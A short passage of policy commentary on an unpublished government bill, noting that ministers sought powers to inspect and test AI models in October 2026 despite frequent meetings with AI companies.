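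The government has not published a draft of the bill, so outsiders can't compare it with what companies asked for. In October 2026, after the summer's cyberattacks, ministers asked Parliament for powers to inspect and test AI models, even though companies had met the ministers' department about five times a week. That also counts against the idea that companies' access simply led to inaction.
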